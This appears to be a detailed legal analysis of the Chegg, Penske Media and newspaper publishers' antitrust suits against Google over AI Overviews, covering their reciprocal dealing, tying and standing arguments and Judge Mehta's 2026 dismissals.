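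Penske Media Corporation said the condition harmed competition in both search and publishing. It said Google strengthened its hold on search by getting free content that rival AI services had to buy, and left publishers with less to spend on articles by keeping readers on its own pages. Penske asked the court to treat the arrangement as illegal per se or, failing that, to weigh its effects. Under the per se rule, the condition has to affect only a "not insubstantial" amount of commerce. Penske cited a 1969 case in which about $200,000 was enough and said its own content had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the amount of commerce was unlikely to be a problem if the court accepted that there was a condition.

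Penske argued that a separate opt-out would not end the coercion. AI Overviews contain links and sit above the ordinary results, so a publisher that refuses loses that position to one that accepts. This gives each publisher a reason to accept, even if all would be better off refusing together. Penske called this a "race to the bottom".

The argument explains why Google's later opt-out switch might not satisfy publishers, but it also allowed Google to reply, in its January 2026 motion, that any pressure on Penske came from other publishers competing for the same readers. Penske answered that publishers accept the terms because Google is a monopolist. Both can be true, because competition among publishers makes each of them afraid to refuse, and Google's share of search increases what they lose by refusing. But if publishers would compete this way even with four equally popular search engines,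 it is hard to blame Google's monopoly.

### The other counts in the original complaint

The original complaint had six counts. Besides the two for reciprocal dealing, Penske claimed monopoly leveraging, monopolization, attempted monopolization and unjust enrichment.

Monopoly leveraging means using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. Penske said Google was using search to take over online publishing. Penske acknowledged in its brief that some courts doubt whether leveraging is still a separate claim. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said that leveraging requires a dangerous probability of monopolizing the second market, which makes it hard to distinguish from attempted monopolization.

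For attempted monopolization, Penske therefore had to show that Google was close to dominating online publishing. In the brief, Penske called Google's share "significant" and noted that more than 80 per cent of searches with an AI Overview ended without a click and that nearly 90 per cent of the queries that trigger one seek information. Neither figure is a market share, since the first measures what people do after they see an overview and the second measures what kind of question they ask. Penske had better evidence of intent, including the April 2024 documents and a 2023 presentation in which a Google DeepMind scientist wrote that "direct answers reduce search referral traffic". But knowing that a product will reduce visits to publishers is different from intending to monopolize publishing.

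The monopolization count concerned general search, where Google's power was not in doubt. To show that free content gave Google an advantage over AI rivals, Penske quoted an OpenAI executive's testimony that his company lacked Google's "leverage" because it sent publishers less traffic. Google replied that the victims of such a scheme would be its rivals, not Penske. Penske relied on *Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982), in which a patient sued her insurer for refusing to reimburse her psychologist's bills. The alleged targets were psychologists, but the Supreme Court let her sue because her loss was the means of harming them. The comparison is only partly apt, because refusing reimbursement directly discouraged patients from seeing psychologists, while Google's not paying Penske leaves OpenAI as free as before to license *Rolling Stone*.

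Penske based its unjust enrichment claim mainly on training. It cited a 2024 study by the publisher Ziff Davis that found Penske among the largest news and media publishers in C4, a collection of web text that Google built and used for an earlier model. Copyright law could override the claim, so Penske argued that much of Google's gain fell outside that law, because models do not memorise most of their training data and overviews often do not closely resemble their sources. To argue this, Penske had to play down the similarity between the overviews and its articles, which it had emphasised with the *WWD* and *Hollywood Reporter* screenshots. It asked for a fair price for its content or the profits Google had made from it.

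### Google's November motion and the amended complaint

Google moved to dismiss the original complaint on 6 November 2025, according to The Fashion Law's *Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC*. MediaPost's *Google Asks For Dismissal Of Penske Media Scraping Suit* reported that Google asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would stop Penske from bringing the same claims again. Google argued that there was no agreement, as it had against Chegg.

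Google also called Penske's alleged online publishing market "massively overbroad and implausible", according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search*. Google said nobody could monopolize a category with no clear limits, and that answering a question does not stop publishers from competing for readers. On unjust enrichment, it said Penske had not alleged that Google obtained the content by fraud, coercion or mistake. The objection to the market was much stronger than the point about coercion, which was the weakest of these because Penske had alleged coercion throughout.

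Google pointed out that much of Penske's wording matched Chegg's. In a footnote to the section on monopoly maintenance, Penske's lawyers wrote that they had last opened one of Google's web pages on 9 June 2025, the day the same lawyers filed Chegg's amended complaint. They probably wrote that passage for Chegg. If so, Chegg's amended complaint may also have contained the argument about an input market, though press summaries do not mention it.

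Penske then amended its complaint to add the tying claim. The new version apparently had seven counts, since Penske was still defending all the original theories in February 2026. Fourteen subsidiaries had joined the original suit as plaintiffs, but the February brief lists only nine. Google moved to dismiss the amended complaint on 12 January 2026. It objected that the lawyers for Chegg and Penske were "now on their fourth complaint" about the same conduct, according to MLex's *Google seeks dismissal with prejudice of amended publisher antitrust claims* (2026).

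### Tying AI Overviews to search

Penske's tying claim alleged that Google makes people who want general search take AI Overviews with it. In this claim, searchers are the coerced customers, and Penske is a competitor in online publishing, the market into which it said Google was pushing the overviews. Penske therefore did not need to prove that Google had made an agreement with publishers, which was the main difficulty with the reciprocal dealing claim.

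The test is much the same as for reciprocal dealing. Google did not dispute its power in search at this stage, but it denied that there were two separate products. According to The Fashion Law, Google argued that an AI Overview is another way of presenting search results, like a featured snippet.

Penske Media Corporation made a reasonable case that search and AI answers are separate products. Google offered search without AI answers for years, and its AI Mode offers AI answers without an ordinary results page. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, lets users turn its AI features off. Mehta had also written in December 2025 that search and generative AI "are not completely interchangeable", though he was comparing search engines with AI products in general, such as chatbots. A chatbot on its own website is easier to separate from search than an AI answer on the results page.

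Penske's tying claim required it to argue that AI Overviews were a separate product from search, and its other claims made this harder. To show that free content strengthened Google's search engine, Penske had said in its original complaint that AI answers were already "an important component" of Google's results pages. A component can also be a separate product, as a browser can be part of an operating system, but Google could use the wording against Penske. Mehta later treated search and AI Overviews as one product in the newspaper publishers' case.

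To argue coercion, Penske relied on an October 2025 ruling by a federal judge in California. The judge let Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, proceed with a claim that Google had tied its own local search service to general search. She inferred that users could not remove the local results because Google's terms forbid them to alter its services. She also accepted that people who read those results without clicking had consumed the product. Penske argued that the same reasoning applied to AI Overviews, which Google gave users no way to switch off.

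The Yelp decision helped Penske more than any older case because it involved the same company, the same results page and the same stage of a lawsuit. However, it did not bind Mehta, and local search is easier to see as a distinct service because people use Yelp for it. Google replied that nobody has to read an overview and that the ordinary links remain below it. That is true, but it does not answer the complaint that the overview takes the best place on the page. Agarwal and Sen found that people clicked much less when an overview came first, which supports Penske on this point.

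Penske cited a projection that publishers could lose up to $2 billion in advertising revenue to show how much commerce was affected. It argued that its losses came directly from the tie because it competed with AI Overviews in online publishing. This argument gave Penske a clearer claim to antitrust standing than a supplier usually has, but only if the court accepted online publishing as a market, the weakest of the seven proposed markets.

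### An agreement without a promise of traffic

Google argued that there was no agreement because it had never promised to deliver traffic. In its opposition of 12 February 2026, Penske Media Corporation replied that Google's side of the bargain was "search distribution", meaning a place in Google's results that leads people to click. Penske argued that Google did not have to guarantee any particular number of visits.

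This is a good answer to the narrow point. A company that rents a billboard has an agreement with the owner, even though the owner cannot make drivers buy anything. The company pays for the chance to reach drivers, and a publisher could likewise supply its pages for the chance to reach searchers.

But a billboard owner does promise to put up the poster. To show that Google had taken on a similar obligation, Penske cited Google's public statements about a fair exchange and its advice that good content will "perform well" in search. It also relied on years of conduct in which publishers admitted Googlebot and Google listed their pages. A judge could infer an understanding from that history, or could infer that Google lists pages because it wants a useful search engine and publishers admit Googlebot because they want readers, with neither owing the other anything. Penske's original complaint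 had used wording that fit the second reading, describing an "expectation" that Google's results would send people to its sites.

Google had cited older cases in which a company bought from its own customers to keep them happy. The courts in those cases found no reciprocal agreement, because one side had simply decided where to spend its money. Penske replied that those courts had ruled after seeing the evidence, whereas Mehta had to accept Penske's allegations as true. It also argued that both sides gave something here, which made the exchange a "bilateral understanding". The first argument is stronger. It means Penske did not yet have to prove an agreement, though it still had to allege facts from which one could be inferred.

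Even if the original bargain was an agreement, Penske still had to show that publishers had accepted the new terms. It argued that they accepted by continuing to let Googlebot crawl their sites after Google began using their pages for AI. It relied on a 1990 decision about a Florida hospital, in which an appeals court described coercive reciprocal dealing as one party using its power and the other acting "in conformity" with the arrangement. That definition closely fits Penske's account because it treats conduct as enough to show acceptance. But the appeals court later vacated the decision on other grounds, which left it with little authority.

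Penske also answered the objection that Google charges nothing for traffic. It said courts recognise that people can pay for a free service with something other than money, such as personal data, and argued that publishers pay with content. Penske responded to Google's claimed right to refuse to deal by citing the Virginia judge who had ruled against Google's advertising business in 2025. She had rejected a similar defence, reasoning that setting a condition on dealing differs from simply refusing to deal. Penske asked for permission to amend its complaint again if Mehta found its claims inadequate, noting that it had not yet had a chance to revise the tying claim in response to Google's objections.

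### Comparing the two suits

The table separates the versions of each complaint where they are known to differ.

| | Chegg | Penske |
|---|---|---|
| Business and revenue | Homework help; mainly student subscriptions | News and entertainment; advertising, retailers' commissions and subscriptions |
| Content allegedly taken | Worked solutions and other study material | Articles, reviews and interviews |
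| Harm alleged | Non-subscriber traffic down 49 per cent in January 2025; fewer subscribers and less revenue | Fewer clicks, with no figure; affiliate revenue down by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024; no payment for AI uses |
| Markets | Original: general search and online educational publishing. Amended: general search; educational publishing possibly dropped | Original: the seven listed above. Amended: the same markets, with AI Overviews also treated as a product tied to search |
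| Counts | Original: reciprocal dealing, monopoly maintenance, attempted monopolization and unjust enrichment. Amended: reciprocal dealing and very probably monopoly maintenance | Original: reciprocal dealing under Sections 1 and 2, leveraging, monopolization, attempted monopolization and unjust enrichment. Amended: all of these plus tying |
| Remedy sought | Original: damages and a court order against Google | Original: triple damages, restitution or Google's profits, and a permanent order against the conduct |

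Penske's tying claim, which press accounts of Chegg's complaints do not mention, was the difference most likely to matter in law. If Mehta found that Google had no agreement with publishers, he would have to dismiss the reciprocal dealing claims in both suits, but Penske could still argue that Google had coerced searchers. The tying claim was also the simplest for Google to defeat, by persuading Mehta that search and AI Overviews were one product.

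Penske's more detailed markets could have helped it establish antitrust standing. Chegg's loss of students looked like the result of competition from a quicker answer, while Penske could describe its loss as an unpaid licence fee in a market where OpenAI and Amazon were paying for similar rights. Chegg had made a similar argument, that Google would otherwise have paid publishers, but Penske gave many more examples. The broader online publishing market covered everything Penske produced but made it almost impossible to show that Google was close to a monopoly.

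Timing also favoured Penske. Chegg filed its last complaint in June 2025, before Mehta described the pressure on publishers in his remedies ruling. Penske could quote that description to him, which gave its account of coercion some credibility, but Mehta had not said that the pressure broke the law or arose from an agreement.

The other differences mattered less. Whether a website sells subscriptions or advertising affects how it calculates damages, not whether Google violated the Sherman Act. Chegg's reported 49 per cent drop in visits was more striking than any figure in Penske's complaint, but Mehta had to assume that both companies had lost visits. The reciprocal dealing claims in both suits rested on the same basic facts, despite Penske's fame and larger number of counts.

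## The March 2026 ruling against two newspaper publishers

On 20 March 2026, while Chegg and Penske were waiting for their rulings, Mehta dismissed an older and broader antitrust suit, *Helena World Chronicle v. Google*. Two local newspaper publishers had sued Google over its treatment of online news, including its use of their articles in AI Overviews. Mehta rejected all five of their claims, partly for reasons that could also defeat Chegg's and Penske's claims.

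### The newspapers and their claims

Helena World Chronicle publishes the *Helena World*, a 155-year-old Arkansas newspaper (Tobitt, *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers*, 2026). Its publisher, Andrew Bagley, puts out three weekly papers with two part-time employees and some freelancers (Dudley, *Publishers lose Google case, for now*, 2026). He also teaches history and runs the athletics department at a community college.

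Helena World Chronicle sued Google in December 2023, when AI Overviews were still an experiment called Search Generative Experience. Its *Amended Complaint* (2024) added a second plaintiff, Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi, which has 25 print newspapers and 22 websites. The two companies asked to represent every American publisher of written online news whose site Google had indexed since November 2019.

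They said Google supplied 95 per cent of the visits news sites get from search engines. The next search engines on Emmerich's list were DuckDuckGo, at 0.17 per cent, and Brave, at 0.15 per cent.

The table lists the five claims and Mehta's reasons for dismissing them, which he gave in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*.

| Claim | What concerned AI | Why it failed |
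|---|---|---|
| Monopolization of general search | Unpaid use of news; the early launch of Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini | No antitrust standing |
| Monopolization, or attempted monopolization, of online news | Training AI on news articles and summarising them in AI Overviews | No plausible monopoly power |
| Tying | Making publishers supply news for AI in return for search traffic | No tying arrangement |
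| Purchases of Android, YouTube and the AI company DeepMind | AI summaries on Android and YouTube; DeepMind's work on AI models | No standing or market power, and too late |
| A 2016 agreement between Google and Apple | Nothing | No antitrust standing |

Google's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes the original complaint as a compilation of other plaintiffs' allegations. That was fair criticism of the parts about Apple and Android, which repeated much of the government's case, but the allegations about AI were closer to what Chegg and Penske later said. The newspapers objected that Google trained its models on their articles, retrieved the articles to answer questions about current events, and displayed summaries above the links. They said a publisher could refuse only by accepting a worse place in the results. They asked the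 court to let publishers leave AI Overviews without being demoted and to require publishers' consent for training.

### Standing in the search market

A company does not have antitrust standing merely because someone else's antitrust violation cost it money. Mehta asked whether the newspapers took part in the market where competition had been harmed and whether their losses occurred there. The newspapers said they took part in the general search market by supplying content and buying search traffic.

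Suppliers can sometimes sue. If cheese makers agree to pay less for milk, the dairy farmer's loss comes directly from their agreement. But if one cheese maker illegally drives another out of business, a farmer who sold milk to the failed company usually can't sue over the lost customer, because courts regard the failed company as the immediate victim.

Mehta thought the newspapers were like the farmer who had lost a customer. They had described weak competition among search engines, but their losses were diverted readers, higher costs and unpaid licence fees. They suffered these losses as news publishers, in a different market from the one in which people choose a search engine.

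The newspapers' complaint was in one way closer to the case about the cheese makers' agreement, because they said that Google, the dominant buyer, took their content without paying. But they based their search claim on the market that searchers use, rather than a market in which search engines acquire pages. Mehta also noted that they never answered Google's argument that their losses fell outside general search. A publisher that defined its market better might therefore have done better.

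His objection to calling the newspapers buyers was harder to avoid. He first argued that if they sold content to Google for traffic and also bought that traffic, the traffic would be both the purchase and the payment. This is not very persuasive, because the same is true of any barter. A farmer who swaps eggs for flour is buying the flour and also receiving it as payment for the eggs.

Mehta's other reason was that the newspapers had alleged no facts showing a bargain. They called the relationship a "transactional arrangement", which he treated as a legal conclusion that he did not have to accept. They did not allege a written or spoken agreement to give Google articles in return for traffic. They had even called themselves "unwitting suppliers", which is hard to reconcile with making a deal. Drawing on what he had learned in the government's case, Mehta wrote that Google generally does not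 give websites money or traffic in exchange for crawling them. In his view, publishers leave their sites open "in the hope that" Google's users will click.

The newspapers had some evidence of an exchange. A senior manager at Google News had spoken of a "balance" between the benefit Google gets from indexing articles and the benefit publishers get from traffic. Google's terms for Search Console and a similar tool also required publishers to grant the company a permanent, royalty-free licence to the content they submitted. Dudley was surprised that this licence did not help the newspapers. But publishers accepted those terms to use the tools, and the newspapers did not allege that Google had promised search traffic in return. The manager's remark shows that both sides benefited, which can happen without an agreement.

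### Monopoly power in online news

For the online news claims, Mehta assumed that an online news market existed and considered whether Google plausibly had monopoly power in it. The newspapers calculated Google's share as 66 per cent by adding up American visits to 215 "news sites" between March 2023 and March 2024. Google and YouTube together accounted for 767.8 billion of those visits.

Mehta called the newspapers' inference "utterly fanciful". The list of sites included Reddit, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the newspapers counted every visit. Someone who watched an old music video on YouTube or used Google to find Amazon's website counted as a reader of news. Nearly 12 per cent of Google queries are attempts to reach a particular site. The total also included visits to the Gemini chatbot but apparently left out people who read the *New York Times* or CNN in an app.

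The figure would change greatly if only visits for news were counted. If Google and YouTube had 66 per cent of the visits, the other sites had roughly 396 billion. If one in ten visits to Google and YouTube was for news, and every visit to the other sites was, Google's share would be 16 per cent. Excluding visits to Reddit and Facebook that had nothing to do with news would raise that share, but the newspapers gave Mehta no way to work out by how much.

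Even a large share does not prove monopoly power if new competitors can enter easily, and the newspapers had conceded that it was "relatively easy to enter the online news market". Mehta contrasted their case with *Fotobom v. Google*, in which he had let a keyboard app maker proceed. Fotobom had used download figures and evidence of how many phones came with Google's keyboard to suggest a share above 50 per cent, and Mehta had considered even that a "close call".

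This was a bad sign for Penske's claim that Google was close to monopolizing online publishing, a broader market in which Penske had not tried to calculate Google's share.

### The claims that came too late

The newspapers challenged Google's purchases of Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and DeepMind in 2014 under the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. A plaintiff has four years to seek damages. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) gives the limit as seven years, but Mehta applied four. The newspapers said the harm became clear only in 2023, when Google launched its AI products and the government's trial made internal documents public.

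The publishers argued that Google had since put the companies it bought to new uses, which can restart the time limit for suing. Mehta replied that adding AI features to Android and YouTube improved existing products and did not make them different ones. DeepMind was developing neural networks when Google bought it and was still working on AI after Google merged it with another research group in 2023. A new use did restart the time limit in a case where Adobe had bought a competing drawing program, stopped developing it and taken its features for its own software.

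The newspapers also said that Google had concealed the violation, but they did not describe how it had misled them or what they had done to find out. Mehta acknowledged that the purchases "may very well have been anticompetitive". None of this affected Chegg or Penske, which were suing over recent conduct, not acquisitions.

### Why the exchange was not tying

The tying claim mattered more to them. Tying requires two separate products and a buyer who is forced to take the second. Mehta found no such arrangement in any of the three versions of the newspapers' claim.

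The newspapers' amended complaint named search traffic as the tying product and news content as the tied product. Mehta pointed out that this describes a single exchange. Publishers receive traffic and supply news, so if anyone is buying the news, it is Google. In a tying arrangement, the publishers would have to buy the second product from Google. Mehta called the arrangement "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another" and said that it was not tying, whether or not Google had used coercion.

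In their reply to Google's motion, the publishers said that they had "inartfully pled" the claim and had meant that Google tied AI Overviews to general search. Mehta held that a plaintiff cannot rewrite a complaint in a brief, and that the publishers had abandoned the original version by not defending it. He considered the new version anyway and agreed with Google that AI Overviews are part of Search. The publishers' own complaint had called AI Overviews a search feature and listed them with featured snippets.

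In a footnote, Mehta also applied the legal test for separate products, under which two products are separate if enough customers want them separately for it to be efficient to sell them that way. He found it hard to imagine demand for one kind of search result apart from demand for Google Search as a whole. A results page may contain links, advertisements, specialised listings and an AI Overview, and he reasoned that if the overview were a separate product, potentially every other kind of result would be too.

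This reasoning is open to question because the test also concerns whether people want the main product without the addition. Some people do want search results without AI answers, since DuckDuckGo lets its users turn them off. Mehta's worry about where to draw the line is reasonable, but the California judge who let Yelp's tying claim proceed in October 2025 was willing to treat local results as separate from general search, and Mehta did not discuss her decision. He said the newspapers had done little more than assert that the products were separate, so a plaintiff with more facts might get a different answer, though his footnote on demand did not depend on the newspapers' lack of facts.

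Mehta suspected that the newspapers had the Gemini chatbot in mind, and he accepted that it "may very well be a separate product" because it competes with ChatGPT and does not appear on the results page. But publishers do not buy Gemini's answers, and the newspapers' complaint was that Gemini took readers away from them. PPC Land suggested that the footnote on Gemini might matter more than the dismissal. The footnote could help someone who objects to Google forcing Gemini on its customers, but it does little for a publisher complaining about the results page.

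### The room left for reciprocal dealing

Mehta's description of the exchange is close to a definition of reciprocal dealing. The newspapers had not brought that claim, so he ruled only that demanding content in return for search traffic is not tying, and did not have to decide whether a monopolist may make that demand. Chegg and Penske had both pleaded reciprocal dealing, their main claim, from the start, and this part of the ruling did not reject it.

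But other passages made the claim harder to win. Mehta cited a passage in Areeda and Hovenkamp's leading antitrust treatise about sellers who demand that their customers supply something in return. According to the passage, courts have never treated this as illegal per se and have instead attributed it to "hard bargaining". Penske was asking for per se treatment, but if Mehta followed the treatise, Penske would have to show actual harm to competition.

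He had doubts about that too. He wrote that the danger in such an arrangement is that the seller might take the whole supply and leave none for its rivals. But Bing or DuckDuckGo can acquire the same articles for their own AI products, much as Google had argued against Penske in January. The newspapers had not disputed this, whereas Penske had at least alleged that rivals must pay for what Google gets free.

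The discussion of standing posed the larger obstacle. Mehta had called the exchange a sale only because he accepted the newspapers' description for the sake of argument, and he repeated in a footnote that they had not shown any agreement to trade content for traffic. If publishers open their sites merely in the hope of attracting visitors, Google has no exchange to attach a condition to. Mehta took much the same view of Chegg and Penske that September.

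### The request for oral argument

Bagley said he was "very disappointed" and that the newspapers might appeal. Chegg and Penske, whose cases were still open, said in the joint motion for oral argument that MLex reported on 4 May that a hearing would help Mehta consider how their claims and briefs differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways".

According to MLex, Mehta denied the motion as "unnecessary" within about a day, but said he would schedule argument, "if needed", when he was ready to consider Google's motions. He declined to commit to a hearing but had not yet rejected the differences they claimed.

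Some of those differences were real, most importantly that both companies had pleaded reciprocal dealing by name, with supporting precedents. Mehta therefore could not dismiss their main claim just by finding that it was not tying. Penske had also defined markets for AI content and for the pages that search engines index. If a court accepted those markets, Penske's lost licence fees would fall inside a market that Google had allegedly harmed, which answered one of Mehta's objections to the newspapers.

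Penske's tying claim also differed in treating searchers as the people Google coerced, so it did not matter that publishers buy nothing from Google. But the claim still required AI Overviews to be separate from search, and Mehta had just held that they were not.

The difference on standing in the general search market was small. In February 2026, Penske Media Corporation had told Mehta that it took part in that market "as a supplier of content and as a purchaser of Search Referral Traffic". Five weeks later he rejected both descriptions for the newspapers. Penske did have a fallback argument, based on the insurance patient in *McCready*, that its unpaid content was the means by which Google harmed rival search engines. MLex reported in August 2025 that Chegg argued it could have relied on other search engines in a competitive market. This also resembled the newspapers' claim that they could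 have bargained with Google's competitors for better terms.

Of the two companies, at least Penske had more evidence of a bargain than the newspapers. It could quote Google's description of a "fair exchange" with the web, as well as internal documents about denying publishers a choice. But Google's phrase was much like the manager's remark about a "balance", which had not persuaded Mehta, and the documents did not show Google offering terms to any publisher.

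## Why the judge dismissed both suits in September 2026

Mehta dismissed both suits in one 41-page opinion. He rejected the main claim, reciprocal dealing, because Chegg and Penske had not alleged facts showing that Google had agreed to anything. He rejected the other federal claims for separate reasons and declined to hear the state-law claims.

*グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), published on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation, dates the ruling to 30 September 2026. Many accounts are dated October because most outlets reported the ruling the next day. The A.V. Club's *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google*, for example, appeared on Thursday 1 October but dates the ruling to Wednesday.

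Mehta found that the companies had not pleaded enough facts to establish "the particular antitrust violations they alleged" (quoted in The A.V. Club). Some coverage made the decision sound broader. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Mehta said antitrust laws don't apply to AI Overviews of news stories. Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026) reproduces a similar summary from the technology site Ars Technica, which said antitrust law doesn't apply because Google had no formal arrangement with either company. But a monopolist can violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act without making an agreement with anyone.

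### No agreement to trade content for traffic

Google had argued that it never promised to "sell" Chegg or Penske any traffic in return for "buying" their content, and Mehta agreed, according to *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026). Chegg and Penske had described no negotiated terms, no commitments and no messages showing a meeting of minds, the legal term for both sides accepting the same arrangement. An email in which Google offered Penske a place in the search results, on condition that it could use Penske's articles for AI, would have been good evidence of one if Penske had accepted by reply.

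Mehta wrote that the companies had alleged an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors if they made their content available free. He put the word in quotation marks and may have taken it from Penske's original complaint. Rao reports that he replied that an expectation is not an agreement but "simply how a general search engine works".

Penske had also relied on the many years in which publishers let Googlebot crawl their sites and Google listed their pages. In March 2026, Google accused Penske of inventing an "unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'", according to MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026). Mehta rejected Penske's argument, finding that a "historical course of dealing" did not imply an agreement. In contract law, courts usually look at a course of dealing, or how two parties carried out earlier agreements, to interpret what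 they meant in a later one. If a bakery has always delivered before seven, a new order that gives no time probably means before seven. That method is less useful when the parties dispute whether they ever had an agreement.

Mehta also objected that the companies' theory would imply a contract between Google and every website in its index. The index includes large publishers, but also small community groups and sites their owners have forgotten, and it would be odd to say that Google had made an agreement with each of them.

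The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because companies often make contracts with enormous numbers of people. Anyone who buys a train ticket accepts standard terms without negotiating them. Chegg and Penske could also have limited their theory to publishers that knew Google was using their pages for AI and kept them open anyway. The more serious difficulty is that a train company shows passengers its terms and owes them a journey, whereas Google could remove a publisher's pages from its index tomorrow, or the publisher could block Googlebot, without breaking a promise.

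*Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Mehta also found that publishers had "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero for Google's crawling. That finding bears on the companies' argument that in a competitive market Google would have to pay to republish their work or train AI on it. The wording is slightly awkward for Mehta, since people normally accede to something that someone has proposed. It also fits ordinary indexing, which brought publishers visitors, better than it fits AI.

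### Whether publishers agreed by their conduct

Antitrust law does not require a formal agreement, although Tobitt's headline refers to a "formal bargain". The Supreme Court held in 1946, in a case against the big American tobacco companies, that a court can infer an unlawful agreement from what the parties did. In *Systemcare v. Wang* (1997), a computer company was accused of tying software support to hardware maintenance. A federal appeals court held that a contract between a seller and a buyer meets Section 1's requirement of an agreement even when the seller has coerced the buyer into accepting the tie.

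Chegg and Penske could use these cases to argue that conduct alone created an agreement. In this argument, Google set a condition by giving publishers no way to leave AI Overviews without losing their ordinary snippets, and publishers accepted it by leaving their pages open.

Mehta answered that publishers let Google's crawler in for their own benefit. A magazine that wants readers will want Google to list its articles whether or not Google has promised it anything, so letting Googlebot in is weak evidence of an agreement between them. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Twombly*, the telephone case that set the standard for motions to dismiss. Customers in that case pointed out that the regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Court thought each company had its own reasons to do so, and it would not infer a conspiracy from behaviour that made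 sense without one.

Self-interest alone cannot settle whether there was a bargain, however, because people enter nearly every bargain for their own benefit. *Twombly* also concerned competitors who might have behaved alike without any contact, whereas Google openly takes text from publishers and sends them readers.

A better test is whether each side acted only because the other did. Publishers clearly did, since Chegg would have had little reason to admit Googlebot if Google sent it no students. Google's side is less clear. It has to read a page before it can list it, so its need for access for ordinary search is technical and not a demand. But Google chose to link that access to AI Overviews, since its internal documents and its later opt-out switch show that it did not have to use the page for both. Mehta's remark about how a search engine works describes indexing well, but it fits AI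 Overviews less well because Google ran a search engine for a quarter of a century without them.

The companies had to show both a condition and an agreement, and older Supreme Court cases about resale prices support Mehta on the agreement. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a manufacturer has generally been free to announce resale prices for its goods and stop supplying shops that charge less. A shop that follows those prices to keep its supplies does not, by that alone, enter into an agreement.

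In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Court said a plaintiff must also show that the manufacturer sought the distributor's agreement and that the distributor communicated it. Spray-Rite distributed Monsanto's weedkillers and claimed that Monsanto had dropped it for selling too cheaply, as part of an agreement with other distributors to keep prices up. The Court upheld a verdict against Monsanto. Part of the evidence was that one distributor had resisted the suggested prices, then told Monsanto it would comply after Monsanto complained to the distributor's parent company.

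That distributor had given in under pressure, and the Court treated its reply as evidence of an agreement. Chegg and Penske had no comparable evidence. Google had published controls, which resembles announcing terms, and the publishers had left their sites open without telling Google that they accepted. *Systemcare* involved a contract between the parties, so the court did not have to infer an agreement from silence. The price cases are an imperfect match, because a shop that follows a price list gives the manufacturer nothing extra, while publishers gave Google text it could use in a new product. But they support Mehta's result better than the point about self-interest does.

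Mehta ruled before the companies could collect evidence from Google. That is a reasonable complaint for most of the case, since only Google knows what its managers intended. It is a weaker complaint about whether there was an agreement, because a publisher would have taken part in one. If Google had offered Penske terms, Penske would have had the offer in its own files. More of Google's internal documents could have strengthened the evidence that Google imposed a condition, but they were unlikely to show that a publisher had accepted it.

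Legal commentators had been more hopeful about the claim before the ruling. Antitrust professor John Mark Newman told the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2025 that it had a chance of success. Daryl Lim, an associate dean at Penn State's law school, thought the March ruling against the newspapers was a setback for Penske but not a decisive defeat. Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation* reports that he stressed the newspapers had lost because of deficiencies in their complaint. A more careful plaintiff might avoid these, and Penske did plead reciprocal dealing by name and in far more detail. However, the antitrust treatise that Mehta cited in March treats a demand for reciprocal supply as hard bargaining. This helps Google argue that such a demand is lawful, but it helps less in arguing that there was no agreement, since hard bargaining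 can still lead to one.

Penske had also pleaded reciprocal dealing under Section 2, which a dominant company can violate by imposing a condition without anyone else's agreement. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), a newspaper that reached almost every family in an Ohio town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolize, without requiring proof that the advertisers had agreed to the condition. But the newspaper's condition kept customers away from a rival, while Google left publishers free to supply anyone else. A publisher relying on *Lorain Journal* would therefore have to show how Google's policy weakened Google's competitors and why the publisher was the right party to sue.

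### Search and AI Overviews as one product

Penske's tying claim alleged that Google forced AI Overviews on people who use its search engine, so it did not depend on an agreement with publishers. According to 久遠, Mehta rejected the claim because Penske had not shown that the overviews were a separate product from search. He had reached the same conclusion in the newspapers' case.

Penske had given Mehta more support for its argument than the newspapers had, including the examples of AI Mode and DuckDuckGo and the California decision in Yelp's case, but none of this changed the outcome. This suggests that Mehta doubted the theory itself and that the newspapers' thin pleading was not the main reason they lost on this point.

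Courts have good reason to be cautious about calling a new feature a separate product. When the D.C. Circuit reviewed the bundling of Microsoft's browser with Windows in 2001, it observed that the usual test is based on what customers wanted before a company combined two things. The first company to combine two products, such as a camera and a telephone, can therefore fail the test even if everyone soon prefers the combination.

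But the D.C. Circuit sent the tying claim back to the trial court to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, rather than treating Windows and the browser as one product. Penske could argue that AI Overviews deserved similar treatment, since nobody can tell from a complaint whether searchers are better off when Google gives them no way to switch the summaries off. Mehta's approach avoids a long trial over each change to the results page, but it lets Google put almost any new service on that page and say it is part of search.

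### Standing to challenge the search monopoly

Mehta dismissed the monopoly maintenance claims because Chegg and Penske lacked antitrust standing, the same reason the newspapers' claims had failed in March. He had already found Google to be a monopolist in general search, but he held that the two companies were not the right plaintiffs to sue over harm to competition in that market.

The leading case on who may sue under antitrust law is *Associated General Contractors v. California State Council of Carpenters* (1983). Carpenters' unions alleged that an association of building contractors had pressed landowners and other builders to hire non-union firms. The Supreme Court held that the unions could not sue because they were neither customers nor competitors in the market where competition had allegedly been harmed, and the builders who lost work had a more direct claim. The Court also worried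 that the unions' losses would be hard to calculate because they depended on a long chain of events.

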